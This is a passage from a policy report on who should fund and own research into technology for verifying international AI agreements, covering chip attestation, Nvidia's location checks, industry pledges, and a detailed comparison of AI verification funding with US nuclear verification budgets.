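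Ammann and Dalrymple argue for public money because they expect the market to undersupply the technology. Many companies would benefit from being able to prove claims about their AI systems, but no single company has both the right skills and enough incentive to develop the means. They compare the technology to the odometer, which let honest sellers of used cars prove the mileage. But if customers want proof as badly as car buyers did, chipmakers should eventually sell it to them. Ammann and Dalrymple answer that this would come too late for the data centres that companies will build in the next few years.

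Much of what the programme would pay for falls outside the narrow count. The listed uses include safety tests that keep a model secret, protection against theft, and control over exported chips. Only some, such as limits on the computing power used for training, resemble terms in an agreement. The $30 million would have to be split, and a treaty negotiator might find that the programme had put commercial customers first.

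### A project in a national laboratory

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes a scenario in which the US government has taken control of developing AI that matches humans at everything. She proposes a verification project in a Department of Energy laboratory, so that the government keeps the option of agreeing with China to slow AI development. She suggests Sandia as the host because it already works on remote sensing and verification.

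The project would be separate from the main AI effort. Verification tools are less sensitive than the models, so staff would need lighter security clearances and could work with foreigners. Some staff would adapt existing methods, for instance to detect undeclared data centres remotely or secret training from energy use. Nvidia would design chip mechanisms under a defence contract, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise the work.

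The proposal makes sense even without the scenario. NNSA's laboratories have decades of experience in convincing a suspicious opponent, and Congress already funds them every year. But Hastings-Woodhouse does not give a cost or say who would choose which claims the laboratory works on.

She also names Britain's Safeguarded AI as a similar effort that the Americans could join. Going by ARIA's revised plans, the programme would contribute skill in formal proof but has no project on verifying agreements. According to Milton, Ammann now leads Safeguarded AI. Ammann has publicly argued for work on verifying agreements.

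### A team in the British institute

Milton wants AISI to own the work, at least in Britain. He suggests starting with tasks that cost almost nothing. AISI staff could review existing projects, including Amodo's, test whether they can disguise training as inference, and ask AI companies which claims matter most to them. Grants and a permanent team would follow, along with joint experiments with other governments on data centres in Britain's new AI Growth Zones. He thinks a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

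According to Milton, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. It could hold similar inspections at a public computing centre without another country's permission.

Milton's case relies heavily on AISI's reputation, which comes from evaluating models, but verification needs people who understand network cards, power supplies and tampering. He would borrow some of them from the National Cyber Security Centre and British chip designers, but AISI would still have to hire for skills it has not needed so far.

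### The proposals side by side

| | Consortium (IFP) | Hardware programme (Ammann and Dalrymple) | National laboratory (Hastings-Woodhouse) | British institute (Milton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets requirements | AIVEC, after asking companies and governments | The programme, in consultation with industry | Unstated | AISI, after asking AI companies |
| Pays | Government, industry and philanthropists | Government, possibly with private donors | US government | UK government, possibly with donors |
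| Does the research | Grantees, prize teams, DARPA and NSF projects | Competing teams or one nonprofit | Laboratory staff and Nvidia | AISI and outside groups |
| Holds test facilities | AIVEC, with donated hardware | Unstated | Unstated | Public computing sites and Growth Zones |
| Puts tools into use | AIVEC pilots them, industry deploys | Industry | Unstated | Private suppliers, perhaps under international rules |
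| Cost | No total; $84 million a year for all of CAISI | About $30 million over three years | None given | £10 million to start |

AIVEC covers the most roles but depends on the most partners. If AI companies lose interest, it loses its donated hardware and part of its leadership. Ammann and Dalrymple's programme is the easiest to fund because its price, goal and end date are clear. But because it ends after three years, it would not be an institutional owner, and nobody would then be responsible for fixing newly found flaws unless industry took that on. A laboratory would last longest because its annual budget would continue after any particular grant ended.

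The proposals could be combined. A laboratory could hold the testbeds and keep the expertise, CAISI could set requirements, and a three-year programme could develop one class of hardware. The United States divided Vela among several agencies in much the same way. The National Academies' findings about today's nuclear programmes suggest that, under such an arrangement, each body would need a formal duty to plan with the others.

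None of the four specifies who would act when an instrument raises an alarm. Even a prototype needs to allow for that step, because frequent false alarms that are tolerable in a laboratory might be disastrous in a crisis.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, has published two proposals that address different problems. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* calls for a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF, in which companies would give access to models and computing time. It also calls for a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including grants. The research would cover AI reliability, agents and hardware security, so only the hardware part could enter the broad count. AI Forge now resembles that consortium. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is about evaluations, specifically who should accredit and pay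 for safety tests.

### Would other governments trust an American owner?

IFP acknowledges in a footnote to its own proposal that a tool designed by the US government may be useless in an agreement with China if Chinese officials suspect a back door. It says that several governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but that starting quickly probably matters more than foreign support because the technology is urgent.

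The objection is stronger than a footnote suggests. DARPA presents AI Forge, which CAISI helps run, as a contribution to "American AI dominance". IFP recommends AIVEC alongside tighter chip export controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies, and it wants American intelligence agencies to test the tools. A Chinese official who read those documents would have good reason to be suspicious. IFP counts US participation as an advantage because it would build confidence that the technology works. That may persuade American companies and allies, but a rival would worry about whose interests the technology serves.

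Speed is still a good reason for one government to fund some kinds of work alone. Either side can repeat an experiment on whether power readings reveal training, no matter who first paid for it. The 1988 nuclear tests are an encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union let Americans use CORRTEX, an American method, at Semipalatinsk after the two sides had agreed on a comparison. The case is weaker for chips that hold secret keys. If an American agency and an American company have already decided who makes the chip and who installs its key, a later invitation to inspect may not be enough to satisfy the other side.

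Ammann and Dalrymple rely on openness instead. Anyone could examine a published design for hidden weaknesses, and outsiders would come to trust it by trying and failing to break it. But a factory could add something that the drawings don't show, so the two sides would also need a way to check the hardware itself, for example by picking devices at random and taking some apart.

Openness also conflicts with the best available testing. The people most able to defeat a verification device work for intelligence agencies, which keep their methods secret. Milton would develop tools in public and have government experts red-team them. The agencies could tell developers which flaws to fix without explaining how they found them, but a Chinese reader would have to assume that they had kept some flaws secret for their own use. Each side would probably insist on having its own experts attack the device.

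A British owner would avoid only a little of the suspicion. AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies, and Milton presents its close relationship with American AI companies as a strength. He reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain could more plausibly act as host, inviting American and Chinese teams to test their tools on its data centres.

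IFP proposes that the US-China dialogue cover which verification technologies the two countries would use, in what settings, and whether they or a third party would do the checking. Chinese officials could then rule out unacceptable designs before AIVEC had spent much money on them, and the consortium could start work without waiting for an agreement.

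## What chipmakers and AI companies contribute

Chipmakers already sell chips with secret keys inside them. They developed these chips for ordinary customers who want to protect their data, and Nvidia has since added software that estimates a chip's location. AI verification could reuse both, but a rival government has good reason to reject chips with secret keys. Reuse would work only if the parties to an agreement trusted the chipmaker as much as those customers do.

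### What a chip can prove about itself

A bank that rents AI chips from a cloud company may worry that the company's staff could read its data. Confidential computing and attestation let the bank rely on the chipmaker instead of the cloud company.

AMD and Intel sell this protection for the general-purpose processors in AI servers, as SEV-SNP and TDX respectively. Both shield a virtual machine, which is a walled-off share of a server, and produce a signed report on the code it started with. Nvidia extends the protection to AI chips, and the big cloud companies rent out machines with these features.

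Nvidia's check on its own chips has four steps:

1. Nvidia certifies a secret key that sits inside the chip.
2. On request, the chip measures its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and signs the result with the key.
3. The Remote Attestation Service, which Nvidia runs, compares the result with Nvidia's list of correct values for approved firmware.
4. The service reports whether the two match.

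A match shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware, but not whether the chip is training a model or running one for customers. To learn that, a verifier would also need to know what code the operator had loaded and what that code does.

### Who controls the keys and firmware

Nvidia certifies the keys, writes the firmware and supplies the correct values that a chip's report is checked against. If it certified an extra key, it could produce valid reports from a chip that doesn't exist. If it approved dishonest firmware, a chip could report one program while running another and still pass the check. A verifier could run the check on its own computer instead of using Nvidia's service, but the correct values would still come from Nvidia. AMD and Intel have the same kind of power over their own products.

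A bank can reasonably accept this risk, since a chipmaker caught faking reports would lose customers everywhere. But Cankaya's worry about pressure from the chipmaker's government still applies to a rival state.

Baker and colleagues rate built-in chip features as potentially the most revealing of their six layers of verification, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They suggest that researchers develop a way to scan a finished chip and check it against its design files, and write open, heavily vetted designs for the security features, which chipmakers would then have to adopt in their leading products. Philanthropists or governments could pay for the scanning method and the designs, but adoption depends on the chipmakers. Engineers could add some versions of network taps and power sensors to chips already in use, which avoids this dependence.

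### Location checks

Nvidia's location software is a version of the "ping" that relies on the chip's confidential computing functions and on timing servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. With a radio link, it could be up to 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without the key.

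Two governments would need to trust Nvidia less if they ran their own timing servers, but they would still rely on the company's keys to know which chip had answered.

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the software requirement or any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

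Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, although the two figures may not include the same chip models. The requirement would also do little for an agreement between the United States and China, because it applies to providers in other countries and Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are near zero.

Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to protect the Tensor chips in its own data centres from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is much easier than verifying a treaty, because Alphabet designs, owns and checks the chips itself.

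When a company holds the keys and runs the servers, the quality of its internal controls matters too. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its top lawyer about chips that may have reached China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman had similar concerns. The interviews took place behind closed doors, so outsiders have only the lawmakers' accounts. Nvidia says it has a team devoted to the problem. It has also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

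| Tool | What it can show today | What the verifier must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing (Nvidia, AMD, Intel) | The protected area started with known code | The maker's keys, firmware and chip design |
| Nvidia's chip attestation | A genuine chip is running approved firmware | The same, plus Nvidia's list of correct values |
| Fleet Intelligence readings | Power use, temperature and performance | Software on the operator's machine, and Nvidia's cloud service |
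| Fleet Intelligence location check | A chip's rough location | Nvidia's keys and timing servers |
| Nvidia's site visits | Which chips were there on the day | Nvidia's staff, and the operator between visits |

### Why nobody can say what the companies spend

Chipmakers report research and development spending as a total, with no figure for attestation or location checks. Even a company's own accountants would struggle to separate the cost, because the parts of a chip that reject tampered firmware are closely tied to the parts that measure firmware for attestation. An engineer who improves them serves banks, export control officials and perhaps future inspectors at once. Fleet Intelligence is free to owners of Nvidia's data centre chips, according to daily.dev, so there are no sales figures from which to estimate its value.

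An estimate based on a share of the research budget would depend almost entirely on the share chosen. If a chipmaker spends $10 billion a year on research, 0.1% is $10 million, which is within Milton's range for the field's total spending, and 1% is $100 million. No evidence supports either percentage, so the work belongs in the broad count without a dollar figure.

### The pledges of October 2026

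On 14 October Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than twice Milton's upper estimate for the whole verification field to date.

Nvidia's pledge falls outside both counts because of its stated purpose. The announcement lists secure agents, the security of open models and protection against real-world threats as the subjects, and does not mention checking agreements. Researchers will build "sandboxes" that confine agents, and tests that measure how safe the agents are. Some of the computing will go to groups led by the University of Oxford and University College London, and to Imperial College London, but most is for other British researchers.

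Verification researchers might still get a share, because Nvidia has not yet settled the providers, technical design or commercial terms. One per cent of a year's computing would be worth $500,000, the same as Saturn Data's flexHEG grant. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the donation would help make future AI "safe, secure" and something that "serves people's best interests" (CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*), a goal broad enough to cover almost any safety project.

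Cloud computing, however, would suit only some verification research. A researcher could use it to practise recomputation or to write training jobs that look like inference, but would need physical access to the machine to clip a sensor to a power cable, fit a network tap or try to break open a tamper-resistant case.

The larger pledge came six days earlier, at a White House science summit. Eleven companies promised a combined $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The other six offered $50 million or $100 million each.

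The money is for research in fields such as energy, health and space, so it too falls outside both counts. The sum is also uncertain, because the companies pledged computing credits and software tools instead of cash, and the White House did not say how long delivery would take or how the values were calculated (The Vanguard USA). Amazon's $50 million is spread over three years. It is also unclear how the companies will set aside computing for scientists while paying customers compete for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*.

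Nvidia's account of its $1 billion differs from the White House's. Nvidia (2026) describes five years of support for universities, investment in quantum computing, and help for cloud companies that serve the government, so an unknown part of the sum may not be computing time for Genesis scientists. Lilly (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that Nvidia hasn't itemised the sum, and adds that the donation will encourage the next generation of scientists to build their work on Nvidia's hardware and software.

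In July the Department of Energy had already announced more than $800 million in commitments from Genesis partners, including scientific expertise, direct funding and computing (*U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments*). Some companies may appear in both totals, so adding the totals could count some pledges twice.

### What AI companies and their staff have promised

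The AI companies' most specific commitments since mid-2026 come from the White House accord. In December its six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed with the government that by the end of 2026 each would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review compliance by then.

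This work will take staff and money, but the companies have not said how much. It is closer to evaluation than to verification, because the auditors will monitor model safety for the companies that hire them. It could still create demand for verification tools, since auditors might use attestation to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

The employees who signed the July letter asked the government to act but did not commit their employers to pay for anything. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would ask much more of the companies. It proposes that, if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Checking that they had done so would mean finding out how each company divides its computing between projects, which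 is among the things it least wants competitors to know.

AI companies have been generous with access to their own products. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits alongside a British pledge to fund a biosecurity lab, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). (The article gives the sums in euros, but its conversion to dollars fits pounds.) These credits could help researchers develop AI inspectors, but would be less useful to a team that needs to take apart a rack of chips.

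| Commitment | Sum | What the companies provide | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Britain | $250 million over five years | Computing | Safety and security of AI agents | Neither |
| Eleven companies, Genesis Mission, October | $2.4 billion | Computing credits and tools | Scientific research | Neither |
| Genesis partners, July | More than $800 million | Computing, models, expertise, some cash | Scientific research | Neither |
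| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity lab | Up to £200 million | Model credits | Detecting biological threats | Neither |
| White House accord | None stated | Internal teams, outside auditors | Safety of the companies' own models | Neither |

On this evidence, AI companies and chipmakers have expressly committed no money to verification since mid-2026. They could easily have lent an engineer's time or a few chips without announcing it. IFP's proposed consortium would openly ask companies to donate hardware.

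### Why a chipmaker might want verification

Export bans already cost chipmakers sales. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand in November, after the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies' use of chips abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). The company had warned in July that restrictions on Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business" (The Standard).

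Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how customers use exported chips, they would have less need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. Checking the chips' location wouldn't be enough, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. Regulators would need to know who is using the chips and for what, which is much closer to what an inspector under an AI agreement would ask. The prospect of more export sales is the commercial incentive most likely to produce technology that a treaty could reuse.

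### Why it might resist

Nvidia has objected to mandatory tracking partly because customers might suspect hidden controls. When lawmakers proposed tracking devices in AI chips, it replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether the location feature could serve as a back door, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia says its software only reads data from the chips and has no "kill switch" to disable them (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*).

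A foreign customer who trusts Nvidia's current software might still hesitate, expecting Congress to demand more. Software that was optional in December 2025 became compulsory for some buyers within a year. Representative Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to check its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). To reduce this fear, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that a verification tool can carry out.

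Cost is a weaker objection, at least for location checks. The Chip Security Act could raise Nvidia's compliance costs, but in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found that having chips signal their location was the cheapest of the bill's options. Nvidia's private assurance to Foster also suggests that the task is manageable, although he concedes that the company's staff never put this assurance in writing.

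Nvidia has also questioned whether verification is needed. In 2025 its chief executive said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," even though a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of its chips had reached China in three months (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). In October 2026 Nvidia still called the diversion negligible. By the end of November, with Congress about to question its chief executive, it was introducing measures to "combat smuggling and diversion". This quick change suggests that political pressure had shaped Nvidia's earlier position as much as engineering had.

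Protecting their designs is a stronger reason for chipmakers to resist treaty-grade verification. Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design files only if Nvidia shows them at least some of its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors might work for a government that is trying to build a rival chip industry. Export control requires much less, because a verification tool only has to satisfy American officials. Nvidia can therefore meet its legal obligations and keep its customers without funding the open designs and outside inspection that might convince a Chinese official.

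## The nuclear and AI sums compared

Only the narrow count gives an AI total in dollars, because nobody outside the chipmakers can price their share of the work. Nearly all of that total is philanthropic money that funders announced or recommended over two years, whereas the Department of Energy's figures are what Congress enacted for a single year.

### The first ratio

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $4.1 million through its 2024 flexHEG round. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call. The comparison with nuclear verification takes four steps:

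1. The two rounds together come to between $6.1 million (4.1 + 2) and $14.1 million (4.1 + 10).
2. Over two years, that is $3.05 million to $7.05 million a year.
3. Congress enacted $102.8 million for Monitoring and Verification in FY2026, which is 15 times the higher AI figure (102.8 ÷ 7.05) and 34 times the lower one (102.8 ÷ 3.05).
4. Adding all nonproliferation R&D brings the nuclear figure to $911.5 million, or about 130 to 300 times the AI figure.

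The range of 15 to 34 is the fairer comparison because nearly all the money on both sides is specifically for verification. The range of 130 to 300 compares a broad nuclear figure with a narrow AI one. A matching AI figure would include chipmakers' spending on attestation and location checks. If that spending and similar work came to $90 million a year, which outsiders can't rule out, the ratio would fall to about 10.

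The two rounds also leave out the $500,000 grant to Saturn Data that Longterm Wiki records for 2024. Adding it gives $3.3 million to $7.3 million a year, which makes Monitoring and Verification 14 to 31 times as large. This range is better for further comparisons.

Philanthropic funding for AI verification may have halved or doubled between 2024 and 2025, which the average doesn't show. Known grants came to $4.6 million in 2024, and Congress gave Monitoring and Verification 22 times as much in FY2026. The announced range for 2025 is $2 million to $10 million, so the FY2026 sum could be anywhere from 10 to 51 times the 2025 grants.

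### Adding the money from 2026

There is no known 2026 grant with a published sum and an express verification purpose. If none was made, the known money is spread over three years instead of two. The average then falls to between $2.2 million and $4.9 million a year, and Monitoring and Verification is 21 to 47 times as large.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund may change this. It estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, and the flexHEG round made up about 4% of its grants in earlier years. If the fund again gave 4% to verification, it would add $0.8 million to $1.6 million, and the ratio would be 19 to 42. A new round devoted to verification would change the ratio much more.

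The only 2026 government money that clearly belongs in the narrow count pays for the red team at Lucid's European testbed, and nobody has disclosed the sum. Congress also provided $45 million for NIST's other AI research in FY2026, besides CAISI's $10 million (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*). Verifying agreements is not a stated purpose of either sum.

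The comparison depends heavily on what counts as verification. Counting all $55 million, along with the philanthropic grants, would bring the AI total to about $60 million a year, and Monitoring and Verification would be only 1.7 times as large. But this would mean counting standards and model testing as verification.

### Counting people instead of grants

Staff numbers offer a separate check on the grant total. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the IFP report that proposes AIVEC, that "by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide. They don't explain the counting method, so it is unclear whether a researcher who spends one day a week on the subject counts as one person or a fifth of one, or whether Nvidia's attestation engineers are included. The word "optimistic" suggests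 that a stricter count would be lower.

Estimating the cost of staff requires a figure per person that covers pay, taxes, benefits and office space. The company that maintains the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant software advertised a software engineering job at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, but doctoral students and many think-tank researchers earn far less. A range of $200,000 to $400,000 per person is a reasonable but unverified assumption for the mix. At those rates, 50 people would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, not including chips.

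The known grants of $3.3 million to $7.3 million would pay for only about 8 to 37 people at the same rates.

Part-time work is probably the most important. The paper by Baker and colleagues lists five authors, three affiliated with RAND, one with the University of Bristol and one with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). None of these organisations works only on verifying agreements. If 50 people spent an average of half their time on the subject, the cost would be $5 million to $10 million a year, which overlaps with the grants.

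General support for research groups could also fund verification without appearing in the narrow count. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.02 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1.61 million for MIRI and $0.31 million for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. All three have published work on verification, but they also study many other topics. Of MIRI's sum, $1.39 million was a matching pledge, which depends on other donors. Even if the three groups spent all $2.9 million on verification, it would close the gap only at its smallest, which is the $2.7 million between the highest grant estimate and the lowest cost estimate for 50 full-time staff.

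Investors pay some of the staff at startups such as Lucid, and universities pay professors who may spend part of their time on verification. The grants date from 2024 and 2025, but Fist and colleagues published their number in August 2026, and the field may have grown in between.

Tom Milton estimates that total spending to date is under £15 million, and possibly £5 million to £10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the lower range is $6.5 million to $13 million, close to the $6.6 million to $14.6 million in known grants. This is weak confirmation, because Milton's company was due to receive the largest flexHEG grant and he probably has the same grants in mind. But his ceiling of about $20 million for all years makes it unlikely that annual spending is as high as $20 million. A cautious range for annual spending is therefore $5 million to $20 million, with the true figure more likely in the lower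 half.

### Other head counts

Many more people work in AI safety as a whole. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The author listed organisations, estimated the relevant staff at each and added them up. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

Fifty people would be about 8% of the technical group if they all belonged to it, but some probably don't. For example, a hardware engineer who builds tamper-resistant cases may work for a company that wouldn't be listed under AI safety.

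Counting by organisation also tends to include too many people. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an employee of one research centre said that it was listed with 25 staff, but that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Including everyone at RAND's technology centre in a count of verification researchers would overcount in the same way, on a larger scale.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has 14 employees, according to its profile on the job board Built In Vancouver. They work on evaluating and auditing AI models, so they fall outside the narrow count despite the institute's name. Including them would raise the field from 50 people to 64 and add between $2.8 million and $5.6 million to its yearly cost, at the rates assumed above.

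### What the nuclear money buys

NNSA spends much of its money on things that AI verification does not need yet and may never need. Subtracting these costs one at a time shows how much of the funding gap they account for.

The high figure falls from $911.5 million to $402.8 million without the budget lines for satellites and other detonation detection, forensics, and the preservation of nuclear expertise. That is still 55 to 122 times the known AI grants. If Proliferation Detection is also excluded, only Monitoring and Verification remains, at 14 to 31 times the grants. The estimate of $62 million for arms control verification alone is 8 to 19 times the grants.

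Some of that $62 million pays for exercises and training, which AI verification will need only when it has tools to use. The Department of Energy does not say how much goes to research. If half does, arms control research still receives 4 to 9 times as much as AI verification.

Large equipment explains less of the gap than one might expect. The Department of Energy lists $83.9 million of capital equipment in its nonproliferation R&D programme for FY2026, about a tenth of the programme's budget. The list probably leaves out satellite payloads, which NNSA hands over to the military. For FY2027 the department adds $25 million for Dirac, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which is more than the highest estimate for two years of AI verification grants.

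AI verification would also spend heavily on equipment if someone paid for it. Fist and colleagues write that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Buying one rack could use up a year of grants at the lower estimate. The field spends little on equipment partly because it has little money, so leaving all equipment out of the nuclear sum would make the two look more alike than they are.

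Both sides of the ratio also leave out intelligence spending. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six layers of verification, but an agency that looks for hidden data centres would not publish the cost, and neither would one that monitors foreign nuclear programmes. The nuclear figures cover the Department of Energy but not the Pentagon, other countries or the IAEA's own budget, so a worldwide total would be larger. The AI grants already include foreign donors and recipients.

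### Vela as a comparison

Project Vela is a closer match for AI verification research in age, since it was a new programme in a small field. ARPA budgeted about $8 million for Vela's first year, or $90 million in 2026 consumer prices. That is 12 to 27 times the annual AI grants, similar to the ratio for Monitoring and Verification today. An economy-wide measure of inflation gives a lower figure of $64 million, or 9 to 19 times the grants. ARPA issued its first Vela work order in October 1959, so the budget covered only about nine months of work.

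Vela then grew much faster than AI verification appears to have done. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, its 1961 budget was 62 to 136 times the AI grants, and its 1963 budget was 105 to 233 times the grants. Vela spent a large share of the 1963 money on satellites. Even if that share was half, the rest of the program would have received 53 to 117 times as much as AI verification does.

If AI verification funding grew as quickly as Vela's budget did, ninefold in three years, it would rise from $4.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2027. No funding on that scale is in sight. But Vela's political circumstances were different, because Eisenhower was already negotiating a test ban when ARPA took it on. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and, as Longview Philanthropy notes, have committed not to deploy AI systems in nuclear command and control, but neither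 step limits how they develop AI. Vela therefore shows only how much a government may spend on a young verification field when it wants an agreement.

Fist and colleagues want DARPA to follow Vela's precedent but do not say at what scale. They also want $84 million a year for CAISI, which is close to Vela's first-year funding in today's prices, but verification would be at most one of the uses of that money.

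### How each choice changes the answer

The table gives each nuclear sum as a multiple of annual AI spending. The first AI column uses the known grants, and the second uses the wider range based on staff costs.

| Nuclear sum | Millions of dollars | Multiple of known grants ($3.3 million to $7.3 million) | Multiple of staff-based estimate ($5 million to $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control verification, FY2026 (estimate) | 62 | 8 to 19 | 3 to 12 |
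| Monitoring and Verification, FY2026 | 102.8 | 14 to 31 | 5 to 21 |
| The same plus Proliferation Detection | 402.8 | 55 to 122 | 20 to 81 |
| The same plus all other nonproliferation R&D | 911.5 | 125 to 276 | 46 to 182 |
| Vela, 1960, in 2026 prices | about 90 | 12 to 27 | 5 to 18 |
| Vela, 1961, in 2026 prices | about 450 | 62 to 136 | 23 to 90 |
| Vela, 1963, in 2026 prices | about 770 | 105 to 233 | 39 to 154 |

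Nuclear verification receives more money than AI verification in every row, whichever AI estimate one uses. The sums are similar, at about $60 million each, only if one compares all of NIST's AI money with the arms control estimate alone.

The size of the gap is much less certain. If only money expressly for verification is counted, nuclear verification gets between 3 and 31 times as much as AI verification. Ratios in the hundreds depend on using the lower AI estimates and on either including satellites, forensics and uranium laboratories or choosing Vela's peak year. Someone could use the same records to defend a ratio of 3, which makes AI verification look reasonably funded, or 276, which makes it look neglected.

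The choice of nuclear budget year barely changes the comparison. The FY2025 sum for Monitoring and Verification, $118.1 million, is 16 to 36 times the known AI grants. If the House's 13% cut to the nonproliferation account fell evenly across its programs, the ratio would be about 12 to 27. The Department of Energy plans for the line to reach $115.2 million in FY2031, so nuclear funding should stay in the same range for years unless Congress decides otherwise.

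A single decision on the AI side could change the ratio considerably. The hardware programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would cost about $10 million a year. If it were funded and all of it counted as verification, Monitoring and Verification would be 6 to 8 times the AI total, down from 14 to 31 times.

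## Whether money, talent or industry access limits the speed of the work

Nuclear verification gets far more money than AI verification, but that doesn't prove that a lack of money is limiting AI verification. The binding constraint is whichever input would speed up the work most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. The usual candidates are money, talent and access to things that chipmakers and AI companies control.

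### How to recognise each shortage

- **Money** is the limit if funders turn away proposals that their own reviewers thought worth funding.
- **Talent** is the limit if groups with money in the bank cannot fill their posts.
- **Access** is the limit if a project with money and staff stops because it cannot get the hardware, firmware documentation or data centre it needs.

All three signs can mislead. Reviewers also reject weak proposals, so a long list of rejections is weak evidence that money is short. A post may be empty only because the salary is too low, in which case more money would fill it. A team that cannot afford a server will complain about access to hardware when its real problem is its budget.

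Two shortages can also delay the same project. Suppose testing a network tap takes two engineers and one server, and a team has only those. A second server won't speed up the team until it hires two more engineers, and new engineers can't do much without a second server. If an interviewer asked this team what it lacked, it could truthfully answer either "people" or "equipment".

### What funders and researchers report

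Outsiders rarely see rejected proposals, unfilled jobs or stalled projects, so most of the evidence is testimony. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, his account of the Berkeley workshop, Cankaya calls the field "bottlenecked by talent and funding". He later adds a lack of capacity to coordinate, but does not rank the three. Some workshop participants presumably wanted grants, which is a reason for caution about the claim on funding.

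Money does not seem to have been the main limit on small grants. Longview's 2025 call gave a wide range, $2 million to $10 million, which suggests that Longview didn't know how many good proposals would arrive. If it had expected to run out of money first, it could have named a single figure. Larger projects are different. The hardware programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would cost three times the top of Longview's range, so the call could not have funded it, however good the application.

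The evidence for a talent shortage is stronger, though still indirect. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers work on verification full-time, and that fewer than three projects in the world have more than five full-time staff. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes the builders as a small group of engineers. But a small field could just as well result from a lack of money, since engineers can't take jobs that nobody has funded.

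Cankaya says the field lacks, among others, data centre networking engineers, cryptographers, specialists in silicon photonics (chips that handle light), and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. Employers outside the field pay well for most of these skills, so the shortage is partly a lack of money for salaries. CAISI faces the same competition for AI experts.

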